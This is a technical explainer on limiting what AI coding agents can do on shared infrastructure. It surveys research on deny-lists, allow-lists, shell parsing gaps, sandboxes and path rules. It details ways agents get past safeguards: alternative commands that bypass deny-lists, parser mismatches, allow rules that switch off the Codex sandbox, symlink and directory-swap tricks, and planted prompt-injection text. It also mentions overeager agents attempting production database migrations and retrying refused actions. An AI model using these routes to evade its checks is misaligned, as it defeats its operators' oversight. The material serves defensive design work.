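# Setting action boundaries for AI agents on shared infrastructure

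## What an action boundary is and what agents share

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file, query a database or change something in a cloud account. The software around the model, called the harness, receives those requests, checks them and carries them out. An action boundary is the limit on what the agent may do or affect, together with whatever enforces that limit. Programmers limited ordinary software in this way long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

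Companies have quickly expanded the access they give to agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine there. The post splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one failure could do, known as the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while every new permission increases the blast radius.

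Much of an agent's access is to systems that other people and programs also use. A boundary written as a list of commands or folders can look complete and still leave a gap, because two systems that look separate may share a disk.

### The path of a tool call

A model cannot read or change a file itself; according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The application runs the operation and sends back the output, and the model then either requests another call or stops. A long task repeats this loop many times.

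What happens next depends on the tool. A shell command becomes a process, which opens files, starts other programs and makes network connections through the operating system. If the command calls a cloud provider, the process sends a request with a credential, a token or key that proves the sender's authority. The service checks the credential against its permission records, then changes the resource or returns an error.

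An action can be refused at each of these stages. An enforcement point is a place where a check can stop an action before it takes effect. The operator can also leave a tool off the list so that the model cannot call it. The information available to a check differs by stage.

| Enforcement point | What a check there can see |
| --- | --- |
| Harness | The tool's name and arguments, such as the text of a command |
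| Operating system | The process, the account it runs under, and the file or address it wants |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it |
| Cloud service | The credential, the operation and the identifier of the resource |

No row lists who else depends on the resource. A check can use that information only if someone has recorded it in a place the check reads.

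Some tool calls don't pass through the customer's harness. Anthropic runs its web search and hosted code execution tools on its own servers. The work is usually complete before the customer's application receives the response, so a rule in that application would come too late to stop it.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the tool call as the point for deciding whether to allow an agent's action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the call as the basic unit of authorization. They argue that an agent with a valid credential may still attempt something the user did not delegate, and that the moment of the call is when identity, permission and purpose can be compared. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful,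 and warn that checks at the final layer of tool calls can leave gaps. For example, when an agent operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, a rule about clicks means very little, whereas the web request that a click produces shows what the agent is doing.

A shell has a milder form of the same problem. One call can start a build script that takes a hundred further steps, none of them visible in the call. Checking every tool call is still worth doing, but the check covers only what is visible in the call.

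### Words, rules and limits

Boundaries for agents come in three kinds: instructions the agent reads, rules the harness checks, and limits the environment imposes. Instructions include the user's prompt and any standing guidance in a project file. Rules are patterns that the harness compares with each tool call. Limits include a sandbox (in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts files, network and processes), a missing network route, and a credential that lacks the required permission.

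Two widely used coding agents keep these kinds apart in similar ways. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. If the user turns on the sandbox, the operating system separately restricts shell commands and the processes they start. For Codex, OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the technical limits from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. The technical limits also apply to the package managers and test runners that the agent launches. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the local version has no network access by default and can write only to the active workspace. In the cloud version, customer-configured secrets are available during setup, but the system removes them before the agent begins work.

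Written instructions can fail because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it lets through. A harness rule gives the same result every time, but it covers only the route it was written for. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code describes two routes to the same files, the built-in file tools and the shell (including anything the shell starts), and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

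Environment limits are the hardest to bypass with words, since they do not depend on the model's judgement or on how a command is phrased. But they are coarse, so a sandbox that permits writing to a folder permits writing to everything in it, including any shared disk mounted there.

### Principles from 1975 and a lost billing file

The standard account of what a good boundary needs is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sets out eight design principles for computers that many people use at once. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. The main benefit is that accidents do less damage. The principle is awkward to apply to agents because nobody knows what the job is until the user types it.

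Default-deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, means denying access unless a rule grants it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An allow-list names the permitted actions, so if someone forgets one, a legitimate user is refused and complains. A deny-list names the forbidden actions, so if someone forgets one, the system allows it and perhaps nobody notices.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A stored result from an earlier check may be out of date, so the system must update it when the authority changes. This applies directly to an agent's saved approvals. The paper also recommends "least common mechanism", which means minimizing the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, because each one is a possible path from one user to another.

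Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and practitioners have adopted some more than others. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become standard in security work while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

A boundary can also fail even when every check works as its designers intended. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for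 debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write output outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became dangerous only when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. The rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen logical operators.

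Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the company. The compiler had no way to express which one it was using. This made it a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for a purpose its requester had no right to. Ambient authority makes this possible by letting a program use a resource just by naming it, because of the account the program runs under. Unix and Windows largely work this way. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a particular file and carries permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to use it.

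An agent started from a developer's terminal is in much the same position as that compiler. It usually runs under the developer's account, with access to whatever files and credentials that account can reach. It takes direction from the user and, in practice, from the documents it reads. The confused deputy problem can recur here because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, the person who requests a task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct.

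### Staging, production and what they share

Companies usually run several copies of a system, known as environments. Production serves real users, and staging is a close copy used for final testing before a change goes live. The two are often not isolated from each other, even though they have separate names.

Cost is one reason to share components between test and production environments. Microsoft's *Architecture strategies for optimizing environment costs* advises against exact replicas of production because of the expense, and suggests merging some test environments, though it warns that they may conflict. It also cautions that the more a test environment differs from production, the greater the risk of missing a bug. Using the same component in both could save money and avoid such differences, but the cloud providers don't recommend going that far. Google Cloud's *Optimize resource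 usage* recommends one database instance for several non-production environments, but separate resources for each component in production, so that an incident spreads less far.

Sharing that extends into production probably has more to do with how a company's systems grew. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, describes many companies as starting with a single account, in which engineers deploy to development and test environments and promote changes to production. Elsewhere AWS describes early experiments that turned into production systems in the same account. Jamison (2026), in *AWS Multi-Account Transition Advisor*, writes that most startups begin this way and eventually find their environments, permissions and billing tangled together. These are a vendor's generalisations about its customers, but the pattern is plausible. Separating environments takes work, and a team has little reason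 to start while a shared disk still functions. One set of credentials and one store of software packages are also easier to look after than two.

Take a small online shop. The login on its staging site has stopped working, and a developer asks an agent to repair it. The agent has a shell on the staging server and can use the developer's cloud credential. Staging has its own web address and its own copy of the application, but three things underneath it also serve production:

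- a storage volume, in effect a disk, which holds login sessions and uploaded files for both sites;
- an infrastructure state file, in which a deployment tool records the cloud resources it manages, for both environments together;
- a package cache, a store of third-party software libraries from which both sites are built.

Suppose the agent finds the volume full of old session files. Deleting them would be a sensible repair on a separate staging site, but here it logs out paying customers, and a slightly broader deletion also deletes their uploads. Or suppose the agent removes an entry in the state file that seems out of date. The deployment tool then loses track of a live production resource and may try to create it again. Or suppose the agent replaces a faulty library in the cache. This fixes the staging login, but the next production build also uses the new version, which nobody has tested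 in production. None of these steps explicitly involves production, and all of them fit the developer's request as worded.

### Four causes of the same deletion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a harmful step. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about the blast radius, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test one. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output to make the agent serve the attacker's ends. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it tests every model for misalignment but did not see it in practice. Its internal log did include cases of overeagerness,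 such as attempted migrations against a production database.

The post's answer to all four causes is to "block the action". Any of them could lead to the same deletion on the shop's staging server, and a check that examines only the call often cannot distinguish them. But a boundary that works against one cause may be useless against another. A note in the prompt that the volume also serves production would probably prevent the honest mistake and might restrain an overeager agent. It would do much less once planted text was steering the agent, and a model with aims of its own could ignore it. A credential that cannot delete from the volume prevents the deletion in all four cases, provided the agent has no other route to the disk. Anthropic's post on containment makes the same point about secrets, noting that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause.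 That post also lists careless and malicious users as sources of harm, which the list of four omits, and limiting the credential works against them too.

Strict limits have drawbacks. The auto mode post calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and some tasks need the network access that isolation removes. A team may reasonably put most of its effort into the causes of harm it meets most often, as Anthropic did when it tuned its automatic reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. Honest mistakes deserve particular attention on shared infrastructure because an obedient agent can still make them. An agent told to leave production alone can believe it is complying and still delete customers' sessions from a disk, because nothing it has read connects that disk with production.

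## Allow-lists and deny-lists for commands and tool calls

The online shop could try to protect its shared disk by forbidding the agent from running deletion commands, and most coding agents accept such rules. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The harness first checks a proposed command against a deny-list and refuses it if any entry matches. It then checks an allow-list and, if an entry matches, runs the command without asking. Every other command goes to a reviewer, either the user or a second language model.

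According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode generally runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking and requests approval for commands that match no rule. In auto mode, a classifier model takes over the reviewing, but the user's deny rules still apply. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that when several rules match a command in Codex, "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow".

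A team can permit a program in general and forbid a few of its uses. Chen and Lin regard the deny-list as the main safeguard, since users approve 93% of the requests they receive.

### The gate as a function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a description of a harness that other applications can embed, write the gate's decision as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

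The state includes facts about the session, such as whether it is read-only. The policy is the set of rules in force. Each rule contains a test on the tool's name, a test on its arguments, a test on the state, and an outcome that applies if all three tests succeed. For each call, Agentao works through these steps until one of them gives an answer:

1. Deny the call if it is on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
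2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool can change things.
3. Deny it if it matches a deny rule written for this run.
4. Go through the host application's rules and take the outcome of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, prompt the user if the tool's description requires confirmation. Otherwise allow the call.

In step 4, Agentao applies the first matching rule, so a broad allow rule placed above a narrow deny rule overrides the deny rule. Codex avoids this by applying the strictest match. In step 6, the default depends on how someone labelled the tool. If a developer adds a tool that deletes cloud volumes and forgets to mark it as needing confirmation, Agentao will allow the call unless an earlier rule catches it.

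The order in which a harness makes its permission checks is easy to get wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn mainly from building one harness, proposes that a harness should apply every prohibition before it consults the permission mode, an automatic reviewer or the user. Joshi lists ways for this to go wrong, such as an old "always allow" overriding a newer prohibition, and Joshi's own harness did not meet the requirement.

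A test on the state could also deny deletions on any disk that production uses, provided someone has recorded that fact there.

### One operation, many commands

A deny rule for shell commands checks text. Chen and Lin define it as a test that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false, and a deny-list blocks a command if any of its rules returns true. But the list's author usually cares about how a command changes the system. Chen and Lin therefore define an operation as a function from one system state to another, for example from a state in which a file exists to one in which it does not.

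Many commands can perform the same operation. For a deny-list L, an operation o and a computer h, this gives three definitions:

- L *blocks* o on h if it blocks at least one command that performs o.
- L *fully blocks* o on h if it also blocks every other command on h that performs o, with any arguments. For every command c and argument list a, if c with a performs o, then some rule in L matches c with a.
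- L *incompletely blocks* o on h if it blocks at least one command that performs o and misses at least one other.

A list is complete for an operation when it blocks every command that can perform that operation. Chen and Lin call any such command that the list misses a bypass. A bypass can be an ordinary program doing what its manual describes, without exploiting a bug.

Whether a list is complete depends partly on what software is installed on the computer. If an administrator installs a new package on the staging server, a complete list may become incomplete without anyone editing it.

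One project on GitHub had six rules to stop an agent from printing files of environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. Each rule named a common program for viewing or searching text. Programs that copy or compare files can print the same contents, and the project had listed none of them. (Rules that name files have further problems of their own.)

Chen and Lin also found a gap in the list of programs that Anthropic built into Claude Code's auto mode. The list covers programs that can run arbitrary code, such as language interpreters and shells, and auto mode sends these to the reviewing model even if the user has put them on the allow-list. It omitted a standard Unix text-processing program that can also start a shell. The omission matters mainly to users whose allow-list covers that program, since commands that aren't on the allow-list normally go to the reviewer anyway.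 Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic, and the report was still under review when they wrote.

### What 1,709 real deny-lists missed

To learn how common such gaps are, Chen and Lin collected deny-lists from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They found 24,453 projects with Claude Code lists and took a random sample of 1,000. Adding the lists for the other two agents brought the total to 1,709 lists containing 13,332 rules.

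They then built ShellSieve, a tool to search for bypasses. For each program on a standard Debian Linux system, a language model read the manual and suggested ways to make the program perform any of seven file operations. ShellSieve ran each suggestion in a sandbox on a marked test file and checked the result. To test for reading, for instance, it checked whether the marker appeared in the program's output. When a suggestion failed, the model had up to five attempts to correct it. ShellSieve then compared what each program could do with what each deny-list blocked.

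Because ShellSieve counted only commands that worked, false alarms should be rare. It probably missed some bypasses, since it considered only those the model generated and excluded combinations of several commands. The search took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford one too.

Chen and Lin call a list fragile if it blocks a file operation at least partly but leaves a bypass. Among the lists that at least partly blocked a given operation, the share that were fragile ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across operations rather than across projects. Part of the spread may come from the number of programs that can perform each operation, which varies enormously.

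Popular projects did somewhat better on four of the seven operations. But at least 44.4% of the lists in every popularity band were fragile, as were more than 46.2% of the lists for each of the three agents. Only 11 of the lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), so the figures for that group are rough.

#### Why the gaps exist

Chen and Lin tested three explanations and accepted two. One is that list authors leave out programs they have never heard of. Using Debian's install counts, Chen and Lin found that less popular programs were more likely to be bypasses, though this pattern was almost absent for deletion.

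The other accepted explanation is that an author may deliberately leave a versatile program off the list because it has legitimate uses, even though it can also perform the forbidden operation. Programs that could perform several of the seven operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a program that can do more things has more chances to get past a list, whatever the author intended. The explanation is plausible, but only the authors could confirm that they left these programs out on purpose.

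Chen and Lin rejected the idea that list authors miss dangerous programs because those programs' abilities are hidden. A program was a bypass for an operation 40.1% of the time when its short help page mentioned that operation, and 5.7% of the time when it did not. These figures show that many bypasses are documented, but they do not quite rule out the hidden-ability explanation, because most programs whose pages never mention deletion cannot delete anything.

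#### The cost of repair

A fragile list can in principle be completed by adding every program it missed. Chen and Lin counted how many additions each operation would need on their Debian system:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range across lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
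| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change a file's owner | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

The often-quoted average of 217 therefore applies only to reading. Preventing changes to file permissions is manageable. To prevent reading, a project would have to ban so many ordinary programs that the agent could hardly work, and recheck the list whenever the installed software changed.

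#### What the study measures

These figures describe what a hostile command could do. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the deny-list and can choose the commands the agent proposes, for instance by planting text for it to read. They did not observe agents at work, so the figures don't measure how often an agent gets past a list without an attacker's influence.

They also treat any list that blocks one way of performing an operation as an attempt to block every way. Some lists were surely written with a smaller aim. If an agent habitually cleans up with one particular deletion command, a rule against that command may prevent most accidents, which may be enough for its author.

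The rule's protection against accidents depends on what an agent does after a refusal. The rule contains an agent that stops and reports the problem, but an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle may find another command, even with no attacker involved. Joshi does not settle whether models retry a refused action in a different form, but recommends that the refusal message state who or what refused and, for firm prohibitions, forbid workarounds. This message may discourage the agent from trying again, but it cannot prevent another attempt.

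### Why allow-lists fail differently

An allow-list follows Saltzer and Schroeder's default-deny principle, so if a command is missing from the list, the user only has to answer an extra question. Its weakness is that an entry naming a program permits everything the program can do, and developers most want to permit versatile programs. A test runner is an extreme case because it runs whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just written.

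Narrower entries help a little. A Codex rule matches the opening words of a command, so it can permit one subcommand of a program without permitting the rest. But it doesn't restrict the words that follow, which may include the name of the server or file to change.

Allow-lists for non-shell tools have the same weakness. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. The user authorises one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, but an attacker has planted text that leads the agent to propose paying $100 to someone called Mallory instead. An allow-list that permits the payment tool would accept either call, because both use the same tool.

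ToolFence, their authorisation system, uses a rule that also covers the arguments. The recipient must be BillPay, the amount must be $100, and the rule allows only one payment. The call that names Mallory fails because the recipient is wrong. A second payment to BillPay also fails, because the first has used up the rule. In the terms of Agentao's function, the rule checks the tool's name, its arguments and the number of uses left, which is part of the state.

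Users don't always state the exact value of an argument. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay whoever is named in a particular bill. ToolFence can then require the recipient to match what the agent read from that bill in the current session. This blocks payment to a name planted in an unrelated message, but it would not help if the attacker had altered the bill. ToolFence can leave arguments that carry no authority unrestricted.

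Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while planted text tries to divert them. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by two percentage points. ToolFence was less effective on AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps, where the attack success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. A language model writes ToolFence's rules for each task, so the results reflect the quality of those rules as well as the value of checking arguments.

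An operator could write similar rules for infrastructure, such as one that lets an agent delete files only on a named volume. The rule would stop the agent from deleting files on other disks, but it would not protect the online shop, because the shared volume has the same identifier whichever site the developer has in mind.

### When the checker and the shell disagree

Command rules also rely on the harness interpreting a command the same way the shell will. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption on eight coding agents. In each, the harness parses the command's text, decides whether to permit it, and passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again by its own rules.

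ParseGap submits each test command to the vendor's own checker and separately runs it in Bash inside an isolated container, while monitors record which programs start and which files change. A violation occurs when the checker permits a command that then does something the policy prohibits. Li traced the violations to 17 separate causes.

In Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, a bug in a shared parsing library could make two commands look like one, in which case the checker did not apply the deny rules to the second. Qwen Code ran its checks in the wrong order. It detected a command nested inside another and flagged it for user approval, but an allow rule for the outer command then overrode the flag.

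Many violations occurred even though the checker had parsed the command correctly. Li assembled 55 cases from programs that people generally consider read-only but that have options to write a file or start another program. Every checker permitted some of them, from 9 for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe has 15 handwritten checks for particular programs and still permitted 20. Stricter checking also sent more harmless read-only commands for review, about 11% for Continue compared with about 2% for Qwen Code.

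Li also had two current models run such commands inside the actual products. Both models caused prohibited effects in all seven products that had restrictive rules configured. In most of these trials, Li told the model directly what to run. Like Chen and Lin's study, the trials show that an agent can bypass the rules, but not how often one would.

#### Reading a command once

Joshi addresses the parsing problem by reading each command in two ways, because one parser cannot be both exact and broad. A strict reading is used to approve only commands it can interpret exactly, and a broad reading is used to refuse anything that might be dangerous. Codex applies part of this idea. OpenAI explains that it splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part, but treats a more complicated script as a single item. A narrow allow rule then fails to match the script, which is the cautious result.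 But a rule that forbids one program inside the script also fails to match, so the harness falls back on its default handling.

Li proposes removing the shell's second interpretation of a command. Li's prototype, ShellPlan, parses the command once into a plan, checks the plan, and starts the listed programs directly without a shell. It also lists the acceptable options for each common program, so an unfamiliar option leads to a question. ShellPlan permitted none of 4,174 attack commands. Six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks with it. Four smaller models finished 18 of 40 harmless tasks with it, compared with 33 without it.

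ShellPlan's coverage of shell features is still limited. In recorded sessions from the agent OpenHands, it approved none of 108 read-only steps because every command began by changing directory, which the prototype does not support.

#### An allow rule that removes the sandbox

The most consequential result is that allow rules in Codex can turn off the operating system's sandbox. When Li set Codex to its read-only sandbox mode and added allow rules for ordinary inspection programs, Codex ran matching commands with no sandbox. Of the 55 cases built from supposedly read-only programs, 39 matched the rules and so would run without restriction. With the sandbox on and no allow rules, none of the 55 changed a file.

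That clean result came from a mode that forbids all writing, which an agent fixing a bug can seldom use. In the mode that lets an agent edit its workspace, 4 of the 55 cases changed files there. The sandbox still confined the damage to the workspace, and none of 968 other attack commands changed anything outside it.

Li calls the missing sandbox a defect, but OpenAI had documented the behaviour. In the May 2026 version of its rules page, OpenAI defines "allow" as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting", and elsewhere it recommends rules for workflows that need a specific exception. But a developer who has asked for a read-only sandbox could easily take an allow rule to mean "don't ask me about this" without realising that it also lifts the restriction.

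Li reported the faults on 22 November 2026 and gave the vendors 90 days before publishing full details. The Codex behaviour was unpatched when the paper appeared. Roo Code and Continue had already closed their projects to changes, so repairs there are unlikely. Li recommends keeping command approval separate from sandboxing, so that approving a command never loosens the sandbox. Until Codex works that way, a user who wants a program to stay inside the sandbox should not write an allow rule for it.

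## Prohibitions that name file paths

The online shop could forbid the agent from accessing the folder that holds a customer's uploads, instead of listing every command that can delete them. This path rule works whichever program the agent uses. But it identifies a file by its path, which is only a name for the file.

### One file, several names

A path is a set of directions: start at the top directory, open this directory, then that one, and take the entry with this name. The operating system follows the directions to an object on a disk, which Unix-like systems identify by a device number and an index number called an inode. Several paths can lead to one object:

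- A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the operating system follows.
- A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. Neither entry is more genuine than the other.
- A mount attaches a disk to a directory. The shop's shared volume can have one path on the staging server and a different one on the production server.
- A rename gives a file a new path, and renaming a directory changes the path of everything inside it.
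- On a file system that ignores capital letters, as macOS does by default, every change of capitals is another spelling of the same path.

A version control repository keeps earlier revisions in its own storage, so a program can print an old copy of a protected file without opening the file's path.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many of the exploits published against coding agents in 2025 and 2026 to checks that approved a name when the action affected a different object. In one case, six coding assistants wrote through a project file that was a link to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the name of the link, so the user couldn't see which file would change. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns that the checkpoints that let a user undo the agent's edits may not cover writes made through links.

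### Resolving the path before checking it

A system should resolve a path, following its links and shorthand to the real location, before checking whether access is allowed. Anthropic found in Cowork, its desktop agent, that if the check came first, a link inside an authorised folder could give access to locations outside it. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the location it resolves to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

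Resolving a path does not help with hard links, because each name is already a real location. Commey's prototype, ZTAC, counts a file's links instead. It requires a person's approval to read a file with more than one link, and it will not start any program while the workspace contains such a file. This is safe but also catches harmless links, including some that version control creates.

A check can also compare paths incorrectly. Joshi gives the example of one that looks only at the opening characters of a path, so a folder called "home-evil" passes as "home".

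Even a correct path check can go out of date before the program opens the file, for example if another process replaces a directory with a link. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. ZTAC has two defences against it. It walks to the file one directory at a time, refusing any link on the way, and compares the inode it reaches with the one it checked. It also prevents the programs it starts from leaving other processes running. Commey tried the directory swap ten times in each configuration. The swap succeeded every time with both defences removed and never with either one in place. Claude Code has a simpler safeguard. When it opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the same location.

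Waiting for a person's approval can stretch the gap between checking a path and using it to minutes. In an early version of ZTAC, an agent could get approval to read a test certificate through a link, point the link at a password file, and then use the approval to read that file. Commey fixed this by tying each approval to the resolved file. Of the eight flaws Commey found while building and reviewing ZTAC, seven came from confusing a name with the object it refers to, which is the mistake ZTAC was meant to prevent. A team writing its own path checks should expect to miss a few such flaws.

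### What harness rules and sandbox rules cover

A team can put a path rule in the harness or in the operating system's sandbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic documents different coverage for each:

| What opens the file | Path rule in the harness | Path rule in the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness's own file tools | Applies | Does not apply |
| A familiar shell command that names the file | Applies if the harness recognises the command | Applies |
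| A script or program that opens the file itself | Does not apply | Applies |
| A shell command exempt from the sandbox | Applies if the harness recognises the command | Does not apply |
| A hook or a local tool server | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A hook is a script that the harness runs at fixed points, and a tool server is a separate program that offers the agent extra tools. Both run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox.

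The sandbox also needs configuring. It is off by default, and when on, it lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless someone denies those paths. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. The University of Vermont notes that its users can widen what the sandbox may read but cannot override an administrator's deny rule in the harness. Anthropic offers administrators a separate setting to lock the sandbox's read exceptions.

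Other products have similar gaps. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could write to a file through the shell after the file tool had refused. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints, including that Claude Code read a denied credentials folder through another tool, and that deny rules blocked a relative path but not the absolute path to the same place. These are individual users' reports, and later versions may behave differently.

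Sandboxes differ in how finely they can exclude files. Commey notes that Landlock, a Linux mechanism for restricting programs, grants access to whole directories and cannot exclude a file inside an allowed directory. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for agent code that uses Landlock for fixed path rules and sends decisions that depend on the running program to a supervising process. Moving the protected file out of the writable folder is simpler, if the project allows it.

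### A file the compiler may read and the agent may not

In one research project, the right policy could not be written as a path rule. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Such programs often contain a group's unpublished models, or models under licences that forbid passing on the algorithms. The agent must not read those files, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the compiler has to read them to build the program. The agent also needs to run the compiler, because its job is to edit the code, build it and correct the errors the compiler reports.

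None of Roy's controls could distinguish the two reads. The agent and the compiler use the same account in the same container, and the agent's shell starts the compiler. The reads differ only in where the file's contents go next. The harness's rules match command text and paths, and its sandbox matches paths, so neither can specify which program may read a file. Roy could write the full policy in the project's instruction file, but the file could not enforce it.

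Roy listed fifteen classes of route by which a protected file's contents could reach the agent, and judged which controls would refuse each one:

| Refused by | Routes | What they include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness rules and sandbox | 2 | A direct read, and a program that re-encodes the file as text |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | Links, interpreters, shell redirection and indirect ways of starting a program |
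| Harness rules alone | 1 | The harness's own file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler printing its source, an allowed build recipe, version history, a hook and a tool server |

The container blocked none of them, because the build needs the protected files to be in the folder the container can access. The compiler is the most awkward route to block, because the sandbox has to exempt the build's commands by name for the build to work, and that exemption covers every mode of the compiler, including those that print a source file in full.

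The counts describe one deployment, and one author made every judgement. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, a direct read and a re-encoding, and the harness refused both. Both attempts used decoy files because a successful attempt on the real files would have disclosed them. Most of the other judgements are inferred from the documentation and from how shells work. Software updates can also change the counts. Anthropic reports that newer versions of Claude Code check a file redirected into a command against the harness's read rules, which may bring one of the seven sandbox-only routes under both controls. The table shows where the gaps are but does not estimate how often an agent would find one.

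#### Five weeks of revisions and 64 refusals

Roy also kept a deny-list for two protected paths and revised it four times in five weeks:

| Version | Rules | Different command names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14 | 10 |
| First revision | 488 | 128 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 |

The last revision added 30 rules but no new commands. Roy had noticed that fifteen commands on the list were forbidden for the protected directory but not for the single protected file. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target, and nothing compared the two. Roy now generates the rules for both targets from one list. That fixes the inconsistency, but Chen and Lin's bypasses suggest that the list may still be incomplete, even though it has stopped growing.

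The rules also blocked harmless work. Over seven weeks, the harness blocked 64 commands. Of these, 54 were chains in which only one part broke a rule, but the harness blocked the whole chain. In a typical case, a rebuild began by deleting the old build folder, and blocking the deletion also stopped the configuration and compilation that followed.

Roy put only four of the 64 refusals in the protected-files category. Of the rest, 28 enforced limits on where the agent could work, 26 stopped destructive commands, five were Roy's deliberate tests, and one fitted no category. Four is a minimum, because Roy gave each refusal one category and considered this one last, and because the search missed refusals by the harness's file tools. None of the 64 interrupted ordinary work on the protected files, but a project that edits such files every day would probably have a different record.

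### Labels on files or profiles of paths

Roy's policy depends on which program is reading, and operating systems have had a way to express that for decades. In type enforcement, which Boebert and Kain proposed in 1985, an administrator assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type. A table lists what each domain may do to each type, and the system refuses anything the table omits. SELinux brings this to Linux. *SELint* (2016) gives the form of its rules:

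allow domain type : class permissions

The class is the kind of object, such as a file or a network socket. For Roy's project, an administrator would give the protected files their own type and let only the compiler's domain read files of that type. A process can change domain when it starts a program, as *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, so the compiler can run without the agent's restrictions even though the agent launched it.

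The case for labels is that they belong to the object. A file keeps its label when someone renames it on the same disk, and a hard link leads to the same label. But a copy is a new object. According to *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), SELinux can choose a new object's type based on the domain that creates it and the directory that receives it. The policy therefore has to cover copies, including those in version history.

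Labels separate two environments only if the environments have different labels. *Analysis of Docker Security* (2015) describes a Docker setup in which the processes in all containers shared one type and the files in all containers shared another. This protected the host, but type enforcement alone would have let one container read another's files, so Docker also needed categories to separate the containers. Likewise, a single label on the shop's shared volume would not distinguish staging files from production files.

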